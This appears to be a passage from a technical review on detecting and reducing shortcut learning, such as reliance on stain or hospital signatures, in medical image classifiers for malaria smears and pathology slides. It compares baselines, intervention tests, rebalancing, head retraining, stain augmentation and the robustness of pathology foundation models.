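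Tissue slides have no irrelevant background to test separately. In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024) instead transform the whole image, for example with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. They expect such transforms to affect the visible content differently from hidden traces of how the image was made. They tested the method on everyday objects, faces and lung CT scans, so its value for stained tissue is unknown.

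### Comparing the network with weak baselines

A classifier's score is more informative when the clinic knows how well a crude method would do. Svatko and colleagues compared pretrained networks with several baselines. One used only the mean, spread and skewness of the values in each colour channel, and another used a network with random weights. For tissue, they also tried cell positions alone and a simple cell count.

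The tissue task was to predict the activity of 50 genes from an H&E image. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured activity, averaged over the genes, so 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Information and model | Kidney cancer | Prostate cancer | Melanoma | Colon cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Cell positions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
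| Whole image, untrained network | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Whole image, pretrained on other kinds of image | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Whole image, pretrained on tissue | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

(Apart from the cell count, each row gives the best model of its kind.)

Networks pretrained on other kinds of image did no better than counting cells for colon cancer, and only slightly better for prostate cancer. The correlation of 0.26 in kidney cancer is better evidence of learning than the 0.41 in prostate cancer, because it is more than twice what the cell count achieved. Networks pretrained on tissue images beat every baseline in all four cancers.

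One task using cell cultures was to find pairs of genes with related functions by comparing images of cells in which each gene had been switched off. Untrained vision transformers did about as well as pretrained ones. Even a single layer of random filters was competitive with the best publicly available models. The pretrained and untrained transformers also ranked the gene pairs similarly, which suggests that both relied on the same simple information.

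ImageNet-pretrained and untrained ResNets both did poorly on this task. Their features varied mostly along two directions, which made it hard to distinguish hundreds of genes. Svatko and colleagues kept the features fixed instead of training the networks for the task, so this result doesn't show that a fine-tuned ResNet would fail at diagnosis.

Training clearly helped in other cases. Two private models, pretrained on very large collections of similar cell images, had about 1.5 times the recall of all the other models and baselines on the gene task. On a separate task, recognising cells treated with the same drug, pretrained networks consistently beat the baselines overall. Untrained networks recognised some drugs just as well, but for at least one other drug, only pretrained networks were reliable. A clinic should similarly report its baselines for each parasite stage or cell type, because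 a good average may come from the easy ones.

If a baseline that uses a simple feature matches the network's score, the score is no evidence that the network has learned anything more complex, although it may have. The simple feature may also be a real sign of disease. Parasites stain purple, for example, so average colour could partly reflect how many a smear contains, and cell count could also reflect real biology.

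Another useful baseline predicts the diagnosis from patient and slide records alone. Sourget and colleagues predicted chest conditions from birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray, with average AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77. A malaria clinic could use the patient's age and the slide's staining date, technician and microscope. If these predicted infection well, the clinic would know which correlations to remove before trusting the network.

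### Changing the image and counting changed diagnoses

An intervention test changes one property of an image while leaving the signs of disease intact. If the classifier then changes its diagnosis, it must depend on that property in some way. This is the most direct of the tests, and it needs no further training.

In the earlier example of two clinics, clinic A had the bluer stain and more infected patients. Researchers could recolour uninfected smears from clinic B to look like A's. If the classifier's output changed from "uninfected" to "infected" for 18 of 100 smears, it would depend on stain. They should also recolour A's infected smears to look like B's. If the output for many of these changed to "uninfected", the errors would match the training data's link between bluer stain and infection in both directions, which would be good evidence of a shortcut. Errors that didn't follow this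 link would point more towards plain domain shift.

Recolouring can itself leave traces, so the researchers need a control. They could use the same software to match some smears to the colours of other smears from the same clinic, then subtract the share of diagnoses that changed from the share that changed in the main test.

For a background swap, researchers would cut the cells out of an infected smear and paste them onto the background of an uninfected one, then do the reverse. Pasting cells onto the background of another smear with the same diagnosis would show how much the cut edges alone affect the result.

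Hou and colleagues ran a related test on malaria cells, adding colour casts, noise, blur and low resolution with increasing probability. At the highest level, accuracy fell by 18.8 points for ResNet-18, 21.8 for MalariaNet and 28.6 for another small network. The test is useful for choosing a network for a cheap microscope, but it can't show which change caused the errors. Blur may also have hidden the parasites, in which case a wrong answer would not indicate a shortcut. A clinic should change one property at a time and have a microscopist confirm that a sample of the altered images is still readable.

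Counting changed diagnoses can miss a moderate effect, because a score can move from 0.95 to 0.65 without crossing a threshold of 0.5, so the clinic should also record changes in the scores. Even if no diagnosis changes in 100 smears from different patients, the true rate of changed diagnoses could still be about 3%. A good result applies only to the property tested, so a classifier that ignores stain may still depend on focus or file compression.

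### Why heat maps are weak evidence

Grad-CAM, a common method for explaining a network's classification, produces a heat map of the image regions that contributed to it. It weights each feature map in a late layer by how strongly that map affects the score for the chosen diagnosis, adds the weighted maps, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Researchers often present a bright patch over a parasite as proof that the network detected it.

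The map is usually too coarse for that. In ResNet-18, the last feature maps are 7 by 7, so each value corresponds to a step of 32 pixels in the input image. Hou and colleagues estimate that a ring-stage parasite spans two to four pixels in a 128-pixel picture of a cell, which is about four to seven pixels at ResNet-18's input size. A bright patch 32 pixels wide would therefore be more than four times as wide as the parasite.

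Even a sharper map would show where the network found useful information but not what that information was. A patch over a parasite could reflect its shape, its colour, or the sharpness of the image at that point. A stain shortcut is especially hard to see because the stain covers everything. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) notes that most analyses examine maps one image at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut.

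One test for spurious features ranks image regions by their importance to the network across a whole dataset. It then compares this ranking with those from two other networks, one trained on balanced data and one trained to recognise the suspected spurious attribute, such as sex. The test worked on photographs of faces, X-rays and brain scans, where the same region tends to show the same part of the body. It would be harder to apply to blood smears, where a parasite can be anywhere.

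Dembinsky and colleagues showed that an explanation map can improve much more than the network's behaviour does. They trained networks with a penalty that pushed the maps towards the clothing and away from the planted shortcut. The share of importance on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy measured after they removed the link between the shortcut and the label rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images of the clothing alone raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

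Hou and colleagues include heat maps of malaria cells but state that these support no claim. Heat maps are still useful for choosing what to test. If one highlights an air bubble, the clinic can remove the bubble and see whether the diagnosis changes.

### A protocol for a clinic with a few hundred labels

1. Record the patient, slide, staining date, technician and microscope for every image. Put all of a patient's images in the same fold, use five folds so that every patient contributes to the test results once, and resample patients to estimate the uncertainty.
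2. Using the same folds, score a constant answer, a model that uses only the records, a model that uses only colour statistics, and an untrained network with a trained head. If any of these comes close to the classifier, find out why before going further.
3. Give each patient a random label, shared by all of that patient's images, and train again. If the results are consistently better than guessing over several repeats, look for patients or duplicate images that appear on both sides of the split.
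4. Give the trained classifier images with the parasites hidden, along with uninfected images altered in the same way. If it can still separate the two groups, look for differences in background, stain and focus.
5. Change the stain, sharpness, compression and background one at a time, with a control for each, and count the diagnoses that change in each direction. Use heat maps only to suggest further changes to try.
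6. Before sharing the classifier, test it on labelled smears from at least one other clinic, including both infected and uninfected patients. Keep these smears out of all training and threshold setting.

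## Ways to fine-tune on few labels with less reliance on spurious features

If tests show that a malaria classifier relies on stain, the clinic can change the mix of training smears, retrain the head, choose which layers to train, randomise the colours, or penalise the network for encoding the stain. Most of the controlled evidence for these remedies comes from datasets much larger than 500 images, and much of it comes from photographs or radiology.

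### Balancing infection within each clinic

A network gains nothing from using a stain that doesn't predict infection. In the earlier example, clinics A and B each supplied 500 smears, but most of A's were infected and most of B's were not. Researchers can remove the link between stain and infection by discarding some of the infected smears from A and uninfected smears from B, or by giving the rarer combinations more weight in the training error.

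| | Original smears | After discarding | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, infected | 400 | 100 | 400 × 1 = 400 |
| Clinic A, uninfected | 100 | 100 | 100 × 4 = 400 |
| Clinic B, infected | 100 | 100 | 100 × 4 = 400 |
| Clinic B, uninfected | 400 | 100 | 400 × 1 = 400 |
| Accuracy of guessing from the stain | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Discarding leaves only 400 of the 1,000 smears. Weighting keeps them all, but the result depends heavily on the 200 rare ones. The effective number of images, by the standard measure (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each image's weight, is 640. This number falls quickly as the link gets stronger. If 475 of 500 smears followed the link, the other 25 would each need a weight of 19, and the effective number would be 95. Those 25 smears might come from only a few patients, whom the network could memorise.

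A single clinic can make the same table with dye batches or staining days instead of clinics. Staining infected and uninfected smears together in every batch is better than correcting the imbalance later. Weighting can't help in the earlier case, where the uninfected smears all came from one afternoon, because no infected smears were stained that afternoon. Balancing can also change the overall share of infected smears, so the clinic should set its threshold using smears in their natural proportions.

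Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, measured the effect of balancing on chest X-rays. In 95% of the training images, patients of one sex had fluid around the lungs and patients of the other did not. The test set reversed this link. An ordinary ResNet-18 had an AUC of 0.46. Repeating images from the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis until all four combinations were equally common raised it to 0.84. The training images came from a collection of about 100,000, so even the rare combinations probably included far more patients than a small clinic would have.

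### Retraining only the head on balanced images

A network that relies on a spurious feature may still have learned the real one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed this with Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographed birds onto other backgrounds. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on images in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. The network's accuracy fell as low as 38.4% on birds with the opposite background, but it classified at least 94% of each kind of bird correctly when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

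The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but its head gave too much weight to the background. Their remedy is to replace the head:

1. Fine-tune the whole network on the unbalanced training images.
2. Discard the head and use the remaining layers to compute features for a separate, balanced set of images.
3. Rescale the features and fit a new head to them by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
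4. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The table shows accuracy on the worst-classified group, such as waterbirds on land. The second dataset, CelebA, is a much larger set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is linked to gender.

| Network that supplies the features | Waterbirds, original head | Waterbirds, new head | CelebA, original head | CelebA, new head |
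|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights, fine-tuned | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Random weights, trained | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet weights, not fine-tuned | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

The new head did poorly on Waterbirds when the network had been trained from random weights, because 4,795 training images were too few for that network to learn good features for birds. Features from ImageNet pretraining were nearly good enough without fine-tuning, because ImageNet contains many animals. They may not be good enough for parasites, given how poorly frozen ImageNet features did on tissue.

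These results only partly show whether the method works with a few hundred images. The new Waterbirds head needed only about 500 balanced photographs, but it used features learned from nearly ten times as many. Kirichenko and colleagues also fine-tuned an ImageNet network on the balanced photographs alone and reached 89.3%. A clinic that can collect 500 balanced smears may therefore do nearly as well by fine-tuning an ImageNet network on them.

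Fitting a new head is harder for a clinic with 500 unbalanced smears. Suppose the proportions match the two-clinic example, with 200 smears in each common combination and 50 in each rare one. If the clinic sets aside a fifth for the new head, it has ten smears in each rare combination, so the balanced set contains only 40 smears to fit a head on a ResNet-18's 512 features. Reusing training images for the head would avoid this shortage, but doing so lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 90.2% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA.

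Another option is to keep all the rare combinations out of the first step, leaving 200 balanced smears for the head. This approach gave 89.9% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA, but it is risky for malaria because stain would predict infection perfectly while the network learned its features. In tests on artificial images, Kirichenko and colleagues could not reliably recover the real feature when the spurious one was a perfect predictor and much easier to learn, as stain probably is.

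Kirichenko and colleagues build their balanced sets by discarding images, and warn that sampling rare groups more often does not make a classifier robust. This seems to conflict with the X-ray results, where repeating images worked well. Training time may explain the difference. Once a network fits every training image, the errors are close to zero, so multiplying them by a weight changes little. But the rebalanced X-ray networks reached their best validation results after about two epochs.

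The closest medical test used skin photographs. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on 16,359 photographs in which only benign lesions had coloured patches stuck to the skin nearby. They then fitted a new head on 240 balanced images, which required pasting patches onto some images of malignant lesions.

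| Lesions | Accuracy, original head | Accuracy, new head |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The score for malignant lesions without a patch rose 21 points, but the score for benign lesions without a patch fell 17. The average of the two rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Most of this change could have come from lowering the threshold for calling a lesion malignant, since the original training set had more than seven benign lesions for every malignant one. The high scores for lesions with patches are also doubtful, because the new head may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

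Le and colleagues found a further problem in heat maps of single features. Some features appeared to respond to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images with one. A new head can keep or drop such a feature, but it can't separate the two responses. Heat maps are weak evidence of this, but the same problem could arise if a feature responded to both parasites and purple stain.

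The last layer may also lack information that earlier layers contain. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) selected features from every layer for the new head and improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. Selecting from so many more features could be a disadvantage with 40 balanced smears.

A clinic that hasn't recorded the stain can balance only the diagnoses. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), balancing only the classes achieved on average 94% of the performance of the fully balanced method on four datasets, compared with 76% without any balancing. It would not help clinics A and B, which already have 500 infected and 500 uninfected smears.

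### Randomising stain and colour

Stain augmentation randomly changes the colours of the training images each time they are used in training. One version, designed for H&E slides, separates the colours into each dye's contribution, strengthens or weakens those contributions independently, and recombines them. Another shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image. Neither version needs site labels or images from other clinics.

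Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) ran a controlled comparison in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*. They trained 760 small convolutional networks on tissue from one Dutch hospital for four tasks, such as finding tumour in lymph nodes, and tested the networks on nine sets of images. Eight sets came from other sources, and one came from the same hospital but with a different stain and scanner. The table gives the mean and the lowest of the nine AUCs.

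| Training method | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and mirroring only | 0.672 | 0.406 |
| Also distortion, noise, blur, brightness and contrast | 0.716 | 0.177 |
| All of these, plus light stain augmentation | 0.949 | 0.879 |
| Greyscale images, all changes except colour | 0.939 | 0.851 |
| Stain normalisation by a neural network, rotation and mirroring | 0.918 | 0.815 |

Stain augmentation raised the mean AUC by 0.23 compared with the same training without it. Without it, the lowest AUC was 0.177, at a hospital in Utrecht, where the network usually ranked healthy tissue above tumour. Stain augmentation raised that score to 0.968. Results at the training hospital fell by less than 1% on average. Adding stain normalisation did not raise the mean further, and the neural network used for it took 26 minutes to process a large slide, whereas augmentation adds no time to a diagnosis.

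These networks started from random weights and used batch normalisation, so they may have been unusually sensitive to colour. An ImageNet-pretrained network might gain less. The networks also trained on hundreds of thousands of patches, although those for the lymph node task came from only four slides.

All the training images for each task came from one hospital, so the experiment tested protection against domain shift but not whether augmentation can break a link between hospital and diagnosis. Breaking such a link may need stronger augmentation. Suppose clinic A's smears are 10% bluer than clinic B's. If training randomly shifts the blue of each image by up to 5% in either direction, the two clinics' ranges still don't overlap, and the clinic can always be identified from the colour. With shifts of up to 20%, three quarters of each range overlaps, and the best guess from colour is right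 62.5% of the time. Tellez and colleagues used 5% and 20% as their light and strong settings for the dyes. The two settings worked about equally well on new hospitals, but this doesn't show which would better remove a shortcut.

Very strong changes can create colours that no laboratory's staining would produce. *RandStainNA* (2022) tries to keep the random stain styles realistic by combining normalisation with augmentation. For Giemsa-stained blood, shifting hue and saturation is simpler than adapting a method designed for haematoxylin and eosin.

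Changing an image's colours doesn't remove other signs of the site it came from. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) lists tissue fixation, processing and scanner hardware among the sources of these signs. A clinic can also randomise blur, sharpening, noise and file compression, as long as the parasites stay recognisable, but it can't easily randomise how a technician spreads blood or how a laboratory cuts tissue.

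### Penalising the network for encoding the site

A network can also learn to make its features less informative about the site. In adversarial training, a second head tries to identify the site from the features used for diagnosis. The layers below it train to minimise

diagnostic error − λ × site error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second head learns to recognise the site while the earlier layers learn to make that harder. This requires a site or stain label for every training image.

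The penalty can make the network ignore real signs of disease. A perfect parasite detector trained on the unbalanced smears from clinics A and B would label 80% of A's smears and 20% of B's as infected, so someone could guess the clinic from the diagnosis with 80% accuracy. The penalty would therefore push the network away from the correct answers. If the researchers first balanced the smears so that both clinics had the same infection rate, a perfect diagnosis would reveal nothing about the clinic.

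The benchmark by Müller and Berens supports trying balancing first. Besides adversarial training, they tested methods that divide the features into one group for diagnosis and another for the confounder, then penalise any statistical dependence between the groups. One method measures dependence by distance correlation, which is zero only when the groups are independent, and another uses a neural network to estimate mutual information. The table shows the AUC on test images where the link between diagnosis and confounder was the reverse of that in training. In the retinal scans, the confounder was an artificial change in fine detail. The fourth column shows how accurately another classifier could recover a patient's sex from the features used to diagnose the X-rays; guessing would give 50%.

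| Method | AUC, X-rays | AUC, retinal scans | Sex recovered, X-rays | Training time, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 min |
| Balancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 min |
| Adversarial and balancing | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 8 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 min |
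| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 min |

On X-rays, balancing alone did as well as any penalty, and distance correlation was almost useless without balancing. On retinal scans, adding distance correlation to balancing raised the AUC by another 0.08 and made results much more consistent between runs. Mutual information worked without balancing, but training took far longer. Balancing alone left more information about sex in the features than the best combined method did, which could matter if a later head used it.

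The networks started from random weights and compressed each image into four numbers, so the ranking may not hold for ImageNet networks with 512 features. The methods also helped less when the spurious feature was less strongly linked to the label in the training data. On handwritten digits, none of them helped much until the link held for more than 85% of images. Müller and Berens also warn that a network prevented from using one shortcut may switch to another.

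*Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI* offers the most direct test on microscope images, though its results are less decisive than its title suggests. It used 9,674 image patches of glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, from patients with lupus. The patches came from three hospitals and had four different stains. Each network had one head to detect lesions with an excess of cells and another to recognise the stain. The researchers varied the weight on the stain head's error from positive, which rewards recognising the stain, to strongly negative, which penalises it.

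Lesion accuracy did not change significantly at any setting, but strongly negative weights raised the uncertainty of the lesion predictions from about 0.06 to 0.5. (Uncertainty in this study is the variance across repeated predictions, but the variance of a single probability can't exceed 0.25, so the scale is unclear.) The stain head's accuracy also fell below the 25% expected from guessing. This means the penalty was too strong, because a network has to recognise the stains to do consistently worse than guessing.

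The alternative was an entropy term, which needs no stain labels and trains the stain head to give each of the four stains a probability of 25%. Stain predictions stayed at chance, uncertainty stayed near 0.06 and lesion accuracy was unchanged. The researchers conclude that entropy helps, but the experiment shows only that it did no harm. The stain head was already at chance when its weight was zero, since nothing had trained it. With the entropy term, it could learn to output 25% for every stain while the features still contained information about the stain. Training a new stain classifier on the finished features would show whether that information remains.

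The networks also had no measurable stain shortcut to remove. Pathologists use all four stains to grade this disease, so stain and diagnosis may have been almost unrelated in the data, though the researchers don't report the counts. If so, the result supports collecting varied, balanced images more than it supports either penalty. The researchers split the data by slide and reported no results for a hospital left out of training, so their results don't show whether the entropy term helps at a new clinic.

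Researchers can correct a network's features instead of retraining it. ComBat, a statistical method, estimates how each centre shifts and scales the features, then removes those effects. On four tissue datasets in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), it gave limited and inconsistent protection against links between centre and diagnosis, and sometimes removed useful information.

### Choosing which layers to train

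Results on which layers to train seem to conflict. In the white blood cell study by Tsutsui and colleagues, freezing the early layers greatly improved accuracy at an unseen laboratory. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2025) got their best results by training only the early layers and freezing the rest (*Uncertainty-Guided Selective Adaptation Enables Cross-Platform Predictive Fluorescence Microscopy*).

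Their network predicted fluorescence images from ordinary images of unstained cells; it did not diagnose disease. The researchers trained it on phase-contrast images and adapted it to brightfield ones, using unlabelled images and an adversarial penalty that made the outputs for the two kinds of image hard to tell apart. The correlation between predicted and real fluorescence was 0.73 without adaptation, 0.77 after adapting all the layers, and 0.85 after adapting only the first three.

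The studies differ in that only Yang and colleagues had images from the new microscope. Suppose a stronger stain raises a filter's typical response from 1 to 2, as in the earlier batch normalisation example. With images from the new clinic, training can change the first layer to subtract the extra 1, so the later layers receive values in their usual range. Without such images, training can only fit the first layer more closely to the old clinic's stain, so freezing it is safer.

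In two experiments on Camelyon17-WILDS, accuracy at a new hospital depended on which layers were trained. Kumar, Shen and colleagues improved accuracy by freezing the first layer. Lee and colleagues instead took a network trained at other hospitals and fine-tuned it on a small number of labelled images from the new one. Accuracy there rose from 86.2% to 90.1% when they trained the last layer, 92.3% when they trained all layers and 95.6% when they trained only the first. The differences were smaller with AdamW.

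Lee and colleagues also found that the last layer was the best layer to train when an attribute was spuriously linked to the label, as in Waterbirds. This fits the results from retraining the head, which can change how the features are weighted without changing the features themselves.

| Situation | Layers to train |
|---|---|
| A malaria classifier from elsewhere, a different stain or camera, and a few local labels | The earliest layers |
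| Labels from one clinic, and a classifier meant for clinics with no images | The later layers and head |
| Features that already detect parasites, a stain shortcut, and a balanced set of smears | The head |
| An ImageNet network, and a classifier meant only for the clinic that labelled the smears | Usually all layers |

Training just the earliest layers works only if the rest of the network already performs the right task. An ImageNet network with a new, randomly initialised head has not been trained to recognise malaria, and adjusting its first layer won't make it able to. A new parasite species or cell type may also require changes to later layers, because the signs of disease are different.

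Adapting to unlabelled images is also risky when infection rates differ between sites. Yang and colleagues assume that the correct outputs have a similar distribution at the old and new sites. If half the old clinic's smears were infected but only 5% of the new clinic's are, making the two sets of outputs look alike could create false positives. The method also helped little with changes in magnification, but a clinic can often correct these by resizing its images so that cells cover the same number of pixels.

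## Whether pretraining on microscope images avoids the problem

Most of the networks described so far were pretrained on photographs. A clinic could instead start from a network pretrained on microscope images, which might raise accuracy when labels are few and help maintain it at sites not seen in training. There is good evidence of both benefits for stained tissue, although the networks also learn to recognise which hospital an image came from. For single cells, the advantage over pretraining on photographs is small or inconsistent.

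### Pretraining without labels

Few microscope collections have anything like ImageNet's million labels, so most microscope pretraining is self-supervised, which means that the training task comes from the images themselves. Ciga and colleagues used a contrastive version, and it beat ImageNet weights on all five of their tissue datasets. Many newer models use a method called DINO or one of its successors. DINO works as follows:

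1. Cut several crops from an unlabelled image, two large and the rest small, and alter them at random, for example by flipping them.
2. Pass all the crops through one network, the student, and only the large crops through a second network of the same design, the teacher. Each network turns a crop into probabilities over categories that have no set meaning.
3. Adjust the student so that its output for one crop moves closer to the teacher's output for another crop of the same image.
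4. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's, for example to 0.996 × teacher + 0.004 × student.
5. After training, discard the layers that produced the probabilities and keep the rest to compute features.

This procedure does not specify which properties the network should learn. Two crops from one slide usually show similar tissue, but they also share a stain and a scanner, so recognising the stain helps the student match the teacher. Random colour changes remove only part of that clue. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) similarly argue in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that self-supervised training rewards features for any recurring structure, including laboratory artefacts.

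Pretraining on slides from more hospitals could either reduce or increase a network's reliance on spurious features. It exposes the network to the same tissue in more styles, which is why *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* expects pathology foundation models to handle new stains and scanners better than ImageNet networks do. But it also gives the network more laboratory styles to distinguish.

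### Does the tissue or the hospital dominate?

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a robustness index to measure this. For each tissue patch i, they found the k = 50 patches with the most similar features and calculated

R = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ),

where j runs over the neighbours of patch i, y is the cancer type, c is the hospital, and 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The index is therefore the number of neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same hospital.

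Suppose the 50 neighbours of one breast patch are divided like this:

| | Same hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer type | 24 | 6 |
| Other cancer types | 16 | 4 |

Thirty neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the hospital, so for this patch alone the index would be 30/40 = 0.75.

De Jong and colleagues tested ten public pathology foundation models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five centres. Only Virchow2 scored above one, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A linear classifier trained on Phikon-v2's features identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the patches showed ordinary tissue and some may not have contained enough information to identify the organ.

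The researchers also classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. When the result was wrong, they checked where the misleading neighbours, such as the colon patches near a breast patch mistaken for colon, had come from. They used only breast and colon cancer for this, because all five centres had supplied both. If the centre had no influence, about one in five misleading neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2 it exceeded 95% among the closest neighbours.

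This finding links the site signature to particular errors. Using a trained head did not fully remove the problem, since logistic regression more often misclassified the patches that the neighbour method got wrong because of the hospital.

### PathoROB

PathoROB, a larger benchmark from 2026, includes about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped develop it, all 20 models tested had robustness deficits, and their features predicted which hospital a patch came from with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue in training.

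PathoROB uses a revised index that leaves out neighbours matching on both counts or on neither:

RI = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours with the same tissue class from other hospitals, and OS counts those with another class from the same hospital. For the breast patch, RI is 6/(6 + 16) = 0.27. For any given set of neighbours, the old index is above 1 exactly when the new one is above 0.5, but the two scales are otherwise different.

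*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports scores between 0.463 and 0.877 for the 20 models, and a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. The models also differed in size and training method, so the correlation doesn't prove that more slides made them more robust.

Scores differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Phikon-v2 scored 0.619 on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas but 0.019 on lymph nodes. Grisi and colleagues also found that only 10% to 46% of the lymph node patches, depending on the model, had any neighbours that the index counts, so the models' scores were based on different patches.

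Their alternative scores each patch using its average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other hospitals (d₁) and to the five nearest patches of another class from the same hospital (d₂). The score, called the margin, is (d₂ − d₁)/(d₂ + d₁), which is positive when tissue matters more than the hospital. On the lymph node data, 13 of 20 pathology models had a positive median margin, but the hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue for between 9% and 99% of patches, depending on the model.

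Grisi and colleagues included DINOv2-B, which was trained on everyday images, as a control. Its median margin of 0.05 was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models, so pretraining on tissue images doesn't by itself make the hospital less dominant.

Models with higher margins also lost less accuracy when the researchers deliberately linked hospital and diagnosis in the training data. The rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals included in training and 0.64 to 0.85 elsewhere.

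### Why these models can still beat ImageNet networks

A network can strongly encode which hospital an image came from and still be the better choice for diagnosis. The table shows how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier identified tumour and hospital from four models' features in the lymph node data.

| Model | Pretraining images | Tumour or normal (%) | Hospital (%) | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
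| Virchow2 | Tissue | 98.8 | 95.7 | 0.20 |
| UNI2-h | Tissue | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.04 |
| Phikon-v2 | Tissue | 95.4 | 99.9 | −0.21 |
| DINOv2-B | Everyday images | 91.9 | 91.2 | 0.05 |

DINOv2-B had the lowest accuracy of any model on both tasks, including the 17 pathology models not shown, although one of those came within 0.1 points of it at identifying hospitals. Pretraining on tissue images seems to have produced features that better distinguish both diseases and laboratories.

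Suppose one feature separates tumour from normal tissue by four standard deviations in a pathology model and by two in an ImageNet network. If the values are normally distributed and the classes are equally common, the best threshold classifies 97.7% of patches correctly in the pathology model and 84.1% in the ImageNet network. A second feature that identifies the hospital perfectly does not affect either accuracy if the head gives it no weight. But if one hospital supplied most of the tumours in the training data, the head would learn to use that feature, as happened in the experiment by Kömen and colleagues. A pathology model can supply better features, but the clinic still has to balance its own training images.

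Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve pathology models with two ResNets. They froze every model and trained a linear head for each of four tissue tasks. In one test, software applied changes such as noise, blur and stain to find the alteration that most increased the error, within a limit on its strength. In another, the researchers held out whole groups of patches with similar features, so that the test patches differed from the training ones.

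The pathology models were more robust overall. Holding out whole groups lowered the AUC of the stronger pathology models by about 0.07 on average, while older pathology models and the ResNets lost up to 0.36. Robustness to altered images improved with model size only up to around 300 to 600 million weights, and models with more than a billion did no better.

A ResNet fine-tuned by a clinic would probably be at less of a disadvantage than this comparison suggests, because ImageNet features work much better on tissue when training can adjust them. Yajnik and colleagues don't say how the ResNets were pretrained, though ImageNet is the usual choice. Their held-out groups were also not separate hospitals.

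Phikon-v2 ranked among the most robust models in tests on altered images but near the bottom in PathoROB. Both results can be right, because a model may recognise a tumour despite added noise and still give patches from the same hospital similar representations. A clinic comparing published robustness scores should check which kind of change each score measures.

Two smaller comparisons had similar results. In *Comparative Analysis of Pathology Foundation Models for Automated Detection*, pathology models beat an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 at detecting clusters of immune cells from their appearance, but performed poorly when the labels came from gene activity. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours. Several pathology models performed well on new stains and scanners, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied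 stains.

### Training the model to ignore the laboratory

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models to try to make the features themselves less dependent on the hospital. They measured the PathoROB index before and after.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 |
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 |
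| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 |
| AquaViT | 0.793 | 0.875 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 |
| H0-mini | 0.814 | 0.868 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 | 0.918 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.87 |

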